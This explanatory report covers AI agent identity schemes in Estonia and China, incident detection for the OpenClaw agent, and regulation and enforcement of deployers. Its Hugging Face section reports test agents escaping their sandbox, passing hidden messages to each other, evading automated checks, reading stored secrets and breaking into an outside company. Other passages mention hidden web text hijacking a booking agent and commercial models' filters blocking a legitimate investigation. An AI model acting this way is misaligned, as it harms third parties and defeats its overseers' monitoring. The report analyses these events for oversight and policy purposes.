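"Agent ID" can refer to several things that solve different problems. In the narrowest sense, it is an identifier, a unique code like an aircraft's tail number. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attaches this code to an agent *instance*, a copy that runs for a particular user with its own history and tools. Two hotels could use the code to establish that the same agent had caused problems for both of them, but they could not determine from the code alone who should pay.

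Finding an agent's owner requires what Chan and colleagues call identity binding. Someone authenticates a person or company, as a bank does when it checks a passport, and then links that identity to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for a lawsuit, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The intermediary could also confirm only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

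Proof of an agent's permissions is separate from proof of who owns it. An agent may provably belong to the travel firm and still have no authority to sign a five-year office lease.

A register is a list in which others can look up a code, such as a car's number plate. The police can use it to find the car's owner, but not to find out whether the owner let the driver take the car.

### A signed request, step by step

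*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, describes how an organisation could use digital signatures to check an agent that declares itself. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another. Anyone with the published key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since.

For the travel firm's booking in Porto, the procedure might go as follows:

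1. The employee grants a permission that sets out what the agent may do, how much it may spend and until when. Here it covers eighteen rooms for three nights in May, at a total of no more than €7,560, and expires on Friday.
2. The agent sends the booking site a reservation request with the permission attached. The *operator*, meaning whoever runs the agent, signs it.
3. The site checks the operator's signature and refuses the request if there is none.
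4. The site compares the request with the permission. It would refuse nineteen rooms, or eighteen rooms on Saturday, or any rooms after the employee had cancelled the permission.
5. The site applies its own limits. For example, it might ask the employee to confirm any non-refundable booking above €5,000.
6. The site makes the reservation and sends the employee a receipt, or refuses and gives a reason. The receipt allows the employee to see and challenge what the agent did.

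Step 5 matters most when somebody has hijacked the agent. Suppose hidden text on a web page leads it to choose a fraudster's hotel in Porto at €139 a room. The signature is valid and the permission covers the booking, so only asking the employee again might stop the booking.

A valid signature from an ordinary key also does not prove who is physically operating an agent or that its code is unchanged, as *Binding Agent ID* (2025) notes. The paper proposes tying the operator's biometric data to a cryptographic proof of the exact program that ran, and describes a working prototype.

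The signature the site receives depends on how the firm gets its agent. If the firm subscribes to a large company's product, that company is the operator and signs the request. The site then knows which supplier the request came from, but not necessarily which customer. If the firm hosts its own software, it signs with its own key, which the site has probably never seen. Somebody has to vouch for that key, and Estonia and China have each proposed a system that could help.

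### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026, Estonia's prime minister backed a plan to let AI act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others could verify and audit, according to the Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal*. The proposal was much more modest than the legal rights for bots that some newspapers reported, according to Ilves (2026) in *Built for Delegation*, a personal account of the public discussion.

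Every Estonian resident has a personal code, which banks, pharmacies and state registers all use to identify them. The code isn't secret, and knowing it doesn't give access to anything. Estonians also delegate tasks to each other through official systems. For example, an accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, with rights the company has granted her, so the tax office knows she isn't the owner and knows what she is allowed to do. If an AI agent uses the owner's login, the tax office can't tell that someone other than the owner is filing, or what the agent is allowed to do.

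In the design Ilves describes, a person would receive a second code, probably starting with 9, in a separate register. The code would belong to the person rather than to any one program, so dozens of agents could use it, and the owner could replace them without registering again. Permissions would attach to the code as they do to the accountant's.

The government then narrowed the plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the draft no longer let companies register, or individuals register more than one agent. The government would assess the results of this first stage before going further. The ten-person travel firm would therefore have to wait, even though economy minister Liina Vahtras had argued for registration in September in an article called *Before we power businesses with AI agents, we need to bridge the accountability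 gap* (2026).

Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent eleven pages of objections, calling the draft incomplete and contradictory, and possibly dangerous if adopted as written. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registering an agent does not make it secure, and that the agent would also need authentication and signing as strong as the national ID card's. If owners gave broad powers to an agent with weaker protection, a thief could attack the agent instead of the card. Estonia's data protection regulator has also questioned what a register entry could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*.

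Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. Her examples were agents that review bank balances or buy flights with their owners' card details. Her reply addresses the worry about legal rights for bots, but not Ansper's. A code that authorises a payment has to be as hard to misuse as the owner's signature, though one that only labels an action as an agent's can be fairly weak.

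No ministry had approved the draft by its deadline. Estonia's cabinet still approved a bill to amend the Public Information Act on 12 November, Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI*. Supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

*Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a companion project from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), examines how a public service can check an agent's authority and record what the agent did. The booking site takes these steps in Loosemore's procedure, and without them a register would be of little use to the organisations that receive agents' requests.

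### China's identity codes

China released its national standard for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, on 26 June. Two of its seven documents cover identity codes and their management. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* describes the documents as guiding technical documents, which are not mandatory. China's standards agency plans to make the identity code mandatory after pilot organisations have tested it, but SESEC gives no date.

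"Identity registration service providers" issue the codes, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026). A provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues credentials, which it can later suspend or revoke. Before two agents work together, each must authenticate the other. The document does not name the providers or specify whether the company that builds an agent or the firm that uses it should register. If the builder registers, a hotel with a complaint might be able to trace the agent only to a software company with thousands of customers, and not to the firm using it.

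State television described the standard as a unified system for all AI agents, Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. But by late July the scheme had issued just over 2,000 codes, all to agents in important industries, according to 每经网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a voluntary pact that includes building systems to verify agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

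### Four hard cases

Some agents operate the owner's own browser, where the owner is already logged in. The website receives the same cookies and account details as it would if the owner were clicking, and Loosemore warns that it may be unable to tell the difference. Neither state scheme helps unless the agent volunteers its code. The website can often still find the owner through the account, but it can't establish whether an agent acted or what the owner had allowed. Loosemore therefore recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation and a way to undo the result, which work whether a human or an agent is acting.

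An agent that starts other agents raises a different problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could link such helpers to the original agent, which the access tokens of individual websites cannot do. A personal code of the kind Ilves describes could cover all the helpers, but it is less clear how Estonia's limit of one agent each would apply to them. China's rule of one code per agent is harder to apply. If every running copy counted as an agent, 67 firms running thirty copies each at the same time would need more codes than the whole first batch. If the helpers used their parent's code instead, the code would not show which of them had made a mistake.

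Copying a permission can also multiply the spending it allows. Suppose the travel firm's agent gives four helpers a copy of its €7,560 permission, and each spends the full amount on a reservation at a different website. Each reservation is within the limit that the website checks, but the total is €30,240. The agent software could divide the budget among the helpers, or the firm could use a payment card with a €7,560 limit, since the card's issuer sees all four payments.

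Whether these schemes can cover a foreign deployer depends largely on where it does business. A Portuguese firm's employees would not normally have Estonian personal codes to link an agent to, and a Portuguese hotel may have no way to check an Estonian code. China could make its code a condition of entering its market, and SESEC warns that all agents operating in China may soon need one. Such a rule would work for a company with Chinese customers and a local office, but less well for someone abroad whose agent only visits Chinese websites. Chinese officials have published the standard in English and plan Russian and Arabic versions, so they seem to hope that other countries will use it too.

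Owners who intend harm have a strong reason not to register, and neither scheme currently requires it. They could also steal a registered agent's credentials. Because registration is voluntary, a missing code is weak evidence of bad intent until nearly all honest owners have one. Suppose 100,000 agents visit a booking site, 100 of them are malicious and unregistered, and the site blocks every agent without a code. It would turn away about 800 honest agents for each malicious one if a fifth of the honest agents had codes, and about ten if 99% did.

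### Who can enrol whom

A few large suppliers could reach 99% much faster than a million separate deployers. Each supplier already has its customers' accounts and often their payment details, and could sign every request its agents make. If three suppliers ran most agents, a booking site could check most requests using only three published keys. Chan and colleagues see this as a natural extension of existing practice, since people already use a Google account to log in to many other companies' websites.

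But a customer that leaves a supplier may not be able to keep the identity the supplier gave it. If the travel firm moves to self-hosted software, it loses the signature that hotels recognise, which would be another obstacle to switching.

An owner could keep the same public code through any change of model or software. The code would also work when the agent runs an open-weight model on the owner's machine. Estonia's approach therefore suits dispersed deployment, at least among private individuals, though mainly because the state has already enrolled everybody in its digital ID system. Estonians use it to authenticate themselves nearly 500 million times a year. A country without such a system would have to persuade each owner to enrol.

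China's approach looks better suited to companies that can register many agents and maintain their credentials. More than 70 enterprises helped write the standard. A person who runs one agent at home would have to go through verification for a program they may replace next month. Large platforms could handle verification for their users, but that would again put the platforms in charge of identity.

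Websites and banks could encourage registration without any law by refusing agents that lack identification. This is easiest for services that deal only with agents. A service that also deals with people and ordinary software must first tell them apart, and Chan and colleagues consider the usual tests for humans unreliable. They suggest a separate entrance for agents, with a simpler interface and higher limits on the number of requests. They expected agents to use it because ordinary web pages were difficult for them, but this advantage fades as agents get better at using those pages. If the entrance also requires a registered code, an owner without one can have the agent use the ordinary pages through a browser instead, so strict refusal may reduce the number of agents that identify themselves as agents.

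Identifying agents and registering their owners would burden some people more than others. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas. Thieves could use records of where each code has appeared to learn which sites a rich owner's agent visits, then plant malicious instructions there. Small deployers would have to pay for certificates if counterparties demanded them, and a certificate may be worth little. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and research cited by Chan and colleagues found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

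Counterparties can limit these costs by asking for identification only when an action could harm them. A booking site could let any agent search for rooms but require a signed permission or full advance payment to reserve them. Advance payment protects the hotel from fake bookings without revealing who the guests are. But the travel firm would have to pay €7,560 months before the trip, while a competitor using a well-known supplier's agent could pay on arrival.

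## Detecting incidents

Tracing an agent to its owner helps only after someone has noticed that something went wrong. An *incident* is an event in which an agent causes or contributes to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that could lead to an incident, although security specialists mostly use the word for weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. If the travel firm's agent books Porto for the wrong month and the guests arrive to find no rooms, that is an incident. If an employee spots the wrong month before paying, it is a near miss. The agent's tendency to confuse dates is a vulnerability even in months when every booking is right.

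The employee who corrects the month has noticed one event. To recognise a pattern, someone has to connect it with similar events, which may have happened at other firms and may look different there. One firm might file the mistake under refunds and another under software trouble.

### What each firm sees

Suppose a fault occurs once in every 10,000 runs of an agent, and 10,000 firms each make 1,000 runs a month. Each firm then expects 0.1 faults a month, or one every ten months. If the faults are independent, the number that a firm sees in a month follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events. The chance of exactly *k* faults is:

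P(*k*) = e^(−0.1) × 0.1^*k* / *k*!

| Faults in a month | Chance for one firm | Firms out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | About 9,048 |
| One | 9.0% | About 905 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | About 47 |

Only about 47 firms see the fault twice in a month, and even they could easily attribute two cases to chance. An observer of all ten million runs would see about 1,000 faults that month, or one every 43 minutes.

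The model provider could be that observer if all the firms rent the same model, though it may process a wrong date without knowing it. If the firms run open-weight models on their own machines, nobody sees all the runs, so the firms can find the pattern only by pooling what they know. If one fault in twenty led to a report and every report went to the same place, that place would receive about 50 a month. An analyst could probably tell that they described the same problem, especially if each report named the model and the agent software version. If the firms sent their reports to 50 help desks, each desk would receive about one a month.

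### OpenClaw's exposed installations

OpenClaw began as a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Users message it through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it can read their email, manage their calendar and order food. Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, an analysis by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and that it became OpenClaw later that week. He warned that "most non-techies should not install this", but the project's website drew two million visitors in one week.

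Many owners wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they put its control page on the public internet, where strangers could find it. Three security companies counted these exposed installations in late January and early February, and the highest count was nearly twice the lowest.

| Company | Result | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 21,639 | Control pages visible on 31 January under either of the program's two earlier names |
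| Bitsight | More than 30,000 | Distinct installations visible on at least one day from 27 January to 8 February, on the default port |
| SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Installations, at 28,663 internet addresses |

Much of the difference comes from the methods. Censys searched for page titles with the two earlier names, so it probably missed copies that already had the new one. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes how Bitsight scanned the whole internet every day and added up the results, so a copy that was online for one afternoon counts as much as one that ran for the entire period. Bitsight also checked only the program's default port (a numbered channel for connections), which owners can change. SecurityScorecard's figures, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, average 1.4 installations per address, so a count of addresses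 would be much lower than a count of installations even on the same day. Censys also saw the number of installations rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, so figures from those weeks are a poor guide to how many are exposed in December.

Censys found that most exposed installations still asked for an access code, though Cruz points out that the software accepted a single-letter code. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the installations it observed as vulnerable, and 12,812 as open to an attack that could take over the whole machine. The 12,812 are 32% of 40,214, so the two figures must be based on different totals or different definitions of a vulnerable installation.

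None of these numbers is a count of incidents. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but a machine can have been breached before its owner installed OpenClaw. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy installation and saw the first probes within minutes. The probes are good evidence that attackers were searching for OpenClaw, but they do not show how many owners lost anything. Some owners may not know whether they did. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) explains that an agent acts with its owner's authority, so an intruder's commands can look like normal use.

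The security companies could find the exposed copies because a scan doesn't require the owners' cooperation. Bitsight could match some of them to organisations in healthcare, finance, insurance and government. But scans can find only what is visible from outside. They would miss a copy on a home computer that accepts no outside connections, and they couldn't detect a fault such as an agent confusing dates.

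Censys found at least 30% of the exposed copies of OpenClaw on Alibaba Cloud's servers, though it cautions that this figure probably reflects what its scans can see as well as where people run the program. SecurityScorecard also found the copies heavily concentrated at large hosting companies. These companies could warn thousands of owners at once, even though the owners have no contracts with each other or with OpenClaw's maker.

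Responsibility for the exposure is less clear. SecurityScorecard says OpenClaw accepted connections from the internet unless its owner restricted it, while Censys says it accepted connections only from the owner's machine by default. Cruz's finding that the installer asked each owner to choose may explain part of the disagreement. He suspects that many people clicked through the setup without understanding the question.

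### Fixes and malicious add-ons

OpenClaw's maker can publish a fix but cannot install it on anybody's machine. By early February, fixes existed for several serious flaws, but only a minority of the exposed copies that SecurityScorecard found were running the latest version. Bitsight also saw people set up new copies of Moltbot after the program was renamed OpenClaw, which Cruz could not explain. This mattered because earlier versions let owners run the program without a password, an option that the first version called OpenClaw removed.

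Slow updating can leave many machines at risk for months. If 30,000 owners had a vulnerable version and a tenth of those who still had it updated each week, about 10,500 would still have it after ten weeks. Owners who never follow news about the program would probably be among the last to update.

Add-ons created a separate problem. OpenClaw users can download "skills", small packages that teach the agent new tasks, and other people write most of them. Infosecurity Magazine reported early in the year that researchers had found hundreds of malicious skills posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 25 June that criminals had started to use another marketplace, and that the skills included two programs for stealing information from Macs. A marketplace can be a control point because its operator can stop further downloads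 of a harmful skill by removing it, but removal does not by itself delete the copies already on people's machines.

More recently, OpenClaw has had a professional security audit, which hobby projects can rarely afford. The security firm Trail of Bits carried it out as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The auditors used AI to search for flaws and had human experts review the results. They confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. One lesson was that software should recheck an agent's permissions during a long task. Otherwise, an agent already at work might still be able to use the company card after its owner withdraws access.

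By 21 September the maker had published the fixes in two versions, one of them a long-term release for people who don't want frequent changes. Owners still have to install either version themselves. One of the main new protections in OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, runs untrusted code in a sealed-off environment, but ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) notes that it is off by default. OpenClaw 2.0 is also easier to install than earlier versions, so it may attract more of the people Steinberger had warned away.

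### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of the safeguards that apply to its customers. The agents were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

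OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and kept the records of their activity, so few organisations have been better placed to notice what their agents were doing. Hugging Face still noticed the intrusion first. The dates come mainly from the two companies' accounts, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew what |
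|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet from a system meant to prevent it | One OpenAI team sees this, and sees agents leaving messages for each other |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 to 8 July | Agents overload a shared internal service, which OpenAI repairs before resuming tests | The leaders of the response don't know about the messages |
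| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Nobody outside OpenAI knows whose agents are responsible, and OpenAI hasn't realised that they are its own |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity on its own systems | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | Both companies |
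| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which draws on OpenAI's full technical report, is the source for the alert on 27 June. OpenAI accepts in that report that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The alert on 19 July came 54 days after the first internet access on 26 May.

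Agents escaped their restrictions in May and June, but as far as anyone has reported, these were near misses that did no serious damage to any outside company. OpenAI's employees noticed several of these events. One team saw the agents' messages, on-call staff assessed an alert, and the security team dealt with a service that had stopped working, but nobody connected these events in time. The security team blocked one route and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, but the agents found a way to exchange new ones within days.

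Hugging Face had far less information. Its monitoring software uses a language model to sort through security signals, and detected the intrusion by connecting several of them. The company later promised that serious alerts would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, so the earlier alert arrangements may have delayed its response.

The attack was carried out by models that their own provider was supposed to be monitoring. To investigate it, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, where no provider could monitor it.

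Hugging Face could not tell from its records who was responsible. It noticed that the agents seemed to use software for security research, but did not know which model they ran on, and reported the case to the police. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July without realising its own involvement. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that its own investigation had found. OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

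### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its own systems before the two teams spoke. Both claims are consistent with the later timeline, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI found the intrusion on its own. The activity OpenAI's team found on 19 July was inside OpenAI, and Hugging Face had told the public about the intrusion three days earlier. The statement did not mention the signs from May and June.

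Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it could trace more of the agents' activity in its records. By 28 July it had found that they had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. Hugging Face could not have discovered these accounts from its own logs. OpenAI was notifying the services' owners, some of whom might otherwise never have noticed.

The full report followed on 26 August. Agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that raised the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and that training may have encouraged this by sometimes rewarding agents for getting around obstacles in unintended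 ways.

OpenAI's later analysis also found a pattern that no single test run could have revealed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Agents facing an apparently impossible task were much more likely to look for help elsewhere. OpenAI also used software to read the models' written reasoning and found that unauthorised communication had increased over the course of one training run. But it had improved that software using what it learned from the incident, so the result doesn't prove that the same method would have caught the behaviour in May.

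Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study the risks of AI, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. They found that the agents had tried harder to evade automated checks than to avoid human attention. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week excludes the signs OpenAI missed in May and June and the six days in which the agents carried on inside OpenAI after the main intrusion, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of those periods.

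### Comparing the two cases

OpenAI took weeks to recognise what its agents were doing, but then quickly stopped the tests, shut down the research model and locked away its parameters. Outsiders described the exposed OpenClaw installations within days of the program suddenly becoming popular, but no one could repair them all. A company that controls every layer may therefore be slow to find a problem but quick to fix it, while a problem spread over thousands of deployers may be publicly known long before most of them have dealt with it.

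The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that holding all the records is not enough. OpenAI had the records, but different teams knew about different events. The observer in the earlier calculation, by contrast, recognises the fault because it looks at all ten million runs together and knows what a fault looks like. A large company can have the same trouble pooling reports as 10,000 small ones, although it can solve the problem by changing its own procedures.

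Two cases are too few to establish which arrangement detects incidents faster in general. The OpenClaw figures concern vulnerabilities, while the OpenAI case was an actual intrusion. OpenClaw was a hobby project only a few months old, and OpenAI was running an unusually dangerous test with reduced safeguards, so neither is typical of agents that do everyday tasks such as booking hotels. Both cases are also known only because somebody eventually found them. The comparison leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, which could include a break-in by a large company's agents or a fault in self-hosted agents that cost thousands of people €20 each.

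### The duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report *serious incidents*. It defines these as events that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not qualify, so the Act would not have required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in May even if everyone there had understood it.

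Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web points out a gap, since this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not just a research model, also took part, and its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. The duty might apply through GPT-5.6 Sol if the damage counts as serious.

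Under the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July. A provider that takes weeks to recognise its own agents is not late under this rule, so the deadline does little to encourage providers to look harder. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to also require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

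For high-risk systems, the Act places the duty to report on the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which may be a software company that rents its model from another company. Under Article 73, this company must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. This duty does not apply yet and would probably not cover the travel firm's agent, but the firm's bookings show why the causal link can be hard to establish.

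Suppose an employee has an AI agent book hotel rooms in Porto for thirty guests, and they arrive to find no rooms reserved. The model may have misread the date. The agent software may have passed on the wrong time zone, an add-on may have filled in the form incorrectly, or the booking site may have just changed its page. Perhaps the employee wrote "first week of May" and meant the first full week. Each company has records of only its own part and some reason to suspect that another company was at fault. Running the agent again may not show what went wrong, because the same request can produce different actions, and the provider may have replaced the model since.

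Statistics can identify a cause without explaining any particular case. If an update to the model doubles the rate of wrong dates from 2 to 4 in every 1,000 bookings, and nothing else has changed, the update is clearly responsible for the increase. But half of the wrong dates would have happened anyway:

(4 − 2) / 4 = 50%

For any one group of stranded guests, there is a 50% chance that the update caused the problem. A regulator could reasonably consider that a "reasonable likelihood", but a company that preferred not to report could reasonably disagree. The provider would also need to know about the wrong dates at other firms, which again requires pooling reports.

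If several companies supply parts of one agent, they might all report the same incident, or each might wait for another to report it. If one company supplies the whole product, it can't blame another company and it has every log, so the causal link is easier to find. But that company alone decides whether to report, and it may have a great deal to lose.

### Incident databases

Public databases collect incidents that no law requires anyone to report. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a case and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find cases in news articles. The software can cover far more articles than a small team of editors could read, but it is more likely to misclassify a story or count one event twice. The monitor also includes "hazards", events that could plausibly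 have led to harm, so it can record some near misses. Software vulnerabilities go into a separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which listed three serious flaws in OpenClaw by early February, though an entry there does not mean that anyone was harmed.

All of these collections depend on somebody noticing a problem and making it public. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

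reports = runs × incidents per run × share of incidents reported

If a database receives twice as many reports about agents as it did a year earlier, agents may have become more dangerous, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested in them. A researcher can't tell which from the number of reports alone.

People probably report a much larger share of the incidents at large companies than of those at small deployers. Newspapers covered the intrusion at Hugging Face for weeks, but no newspaper will cover the travel firm's missing rooms. Suppose that in one year large companies' agents cause 10 incidents and a database records 8 of them, while small deployers' agents cause 1,000 and the database records 10. The two groups would look almost equally dangerous, although small deployers had a hundred times as many incidents. A regulator would learn even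 less from the database about how serious the incidents were, because the few cases from small deployers that made the news would probably be the most dramatic.

Newspapers also seldom report near misses, which are often more common than incidents and can reveal the same faults. In American aviation, pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar system for agents could help small deployers in particular, since the owner of the travel firm could describe a wrong booking without alarming customers. But pilots have a reason to report because they want to protect their licences, while the owner of the travel firm, having caught the wrong month in time, has little reason to do more than correct the booking.

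## Enforcement: whom the authorities can reach

To enforce a rule after an agent has done damage, an authority needs *reach*, which is the ability to find a responsible party, compel it to comply and make the penalty matter. A regulator may know which foreign company runs an agent but have no way to compel it. A court may order the travel firm to repay a hotel when the firm has no money left.

### Fines that small firms cannot pay

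In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice in which people compare what they gain from an offence with the punishment they can expect. For a firm that cares only about money, a simple version of his condition for deterrence is:

*p* × *F* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the fine and *g* is what the firm gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose 10,000 firms deploy agents, and a rule requires each firm to have someone check its agent's payments. The checks cost each firm $20,000 a year. A regulator inspects 100 firms a year at random, so each firm has a 1% chance of being inspected. To deter firms from skipping the checks, the fine must exceed $20,000 / 0.01 = $2 million. A ten-person firm with $300,000 in assets cannot pay that. Its expected loss from skipping the checks is at most 1% of its assets, or $3,000 a year, which is less than the $20,000 it saves.

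| Regulator's approach | Chance of catching a violator | Fine needed to outweigh a $20,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random inspections a year | 1% | $2 million |
| 100 random inspections that miss half of all violations | 0.5% | $4 million |
| 667 random inspections a year | 6.7% | About $300,000 |
| 100 inspections among 500 firms that include every violator | 20% | $100,000 |

Becker pointed out that authorities can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. That stops working once the fine exceeds what the offender owns. The regulator then needs more inspectors or better information about where to look. A model provider's records might narrow the search to 500 firms, but only for violations that leave a trace in the model calls. For example, the calls may look the same whether or not an employee checks the payments.

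Many firms follow rules they could profitably break, because their owners think they should or worry about their reputation. The calculation applies to the other firms.

Lack of money also weakens a firm's reasons to avoid harming people. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell showed that those who can't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care, even if courts always hold them liable. Suppose the firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing losses of $5 million to other people, and the $20,000 check would prevent this. On average, the check would prevent $50,000 in losses a year. But the firm can lose only its $300,000, so the check would save the firm an average of just $3,000 a year.

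Compulsory insurance could change the firm's decision. An insurer that had to pay the full $5 million would charge at least $50,000 a year without the check and much less with it, so the firm would save money by checking. The insurer would need a way to verify that the firm does the check. A law could instead bar firms without enough assets from running risky agents, but that would exclude small deployers and so concentrate deployment.

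### When a supplier can police its customers

Authorities can also put a duty on someone whose help the offender needs. An accountant can refuse to approve false accounts, for example, and a model provider can refuse to serve a dangerous agent. In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman called such parties gatekeepers and set out four conditions for making them enforce the law:

- Penalties that the authorities can realistically impose do not deter serious misconduct.
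- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the offenders want and wherever else they could go.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The $2 million fine shows that small deployers meet the condition about penalties. Model providers have some reasons of their own to act, and they already ban spies and scammers, whose activity damages their reputation. They have much less reason to care whether a travel firm checks its payments. How easily they can detect an offence depends on what it is. A request to break into a bank may be obvious from the text of a call, but the provider can't see that a payment check is missing.

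Two events in 2026 provide some evidence on whether offenders could go to another supplier, although neither began as an attempt to police deployers.

### Anthropic's change for OpenClaw users

In early April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting Pro and Max subscribers use their monthly Claude plans to run OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent program. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that the company cited limited capacity and said it was prioritizing customers who used its own products or paid for each call.

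Anthropic designed its subscriptions for people who type questions and read the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), one copy of OpenClaw running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of model calls at Anthropic's normal prices, while a Max plan cost $200 a month. Few subscribers can have used that much every day, because thirty days at $1,000 would cost 150 times as much as the plan, and the users who complained reported cost increases of 10 to 50 times.

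By one estimate, more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time, though not all used Claude. Anthropic could change the terms for every owner who was a Claude subscriber, and it didn't need to contact their machines to do so. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and an investor tried to dissuade the company from doing so and delayed it by a week. OpenClaw's maker has no such power over its users, many of whom were slow to install even urgent security fixes.

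The users could keep using Claude by buying extra usage or paying for each call, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could also run OpenClaw on models from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. In May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that Anthropic had brought back support for such tools in its paid plans, but with a separate monthly credit. Some customers replied that they were switching to OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of it.

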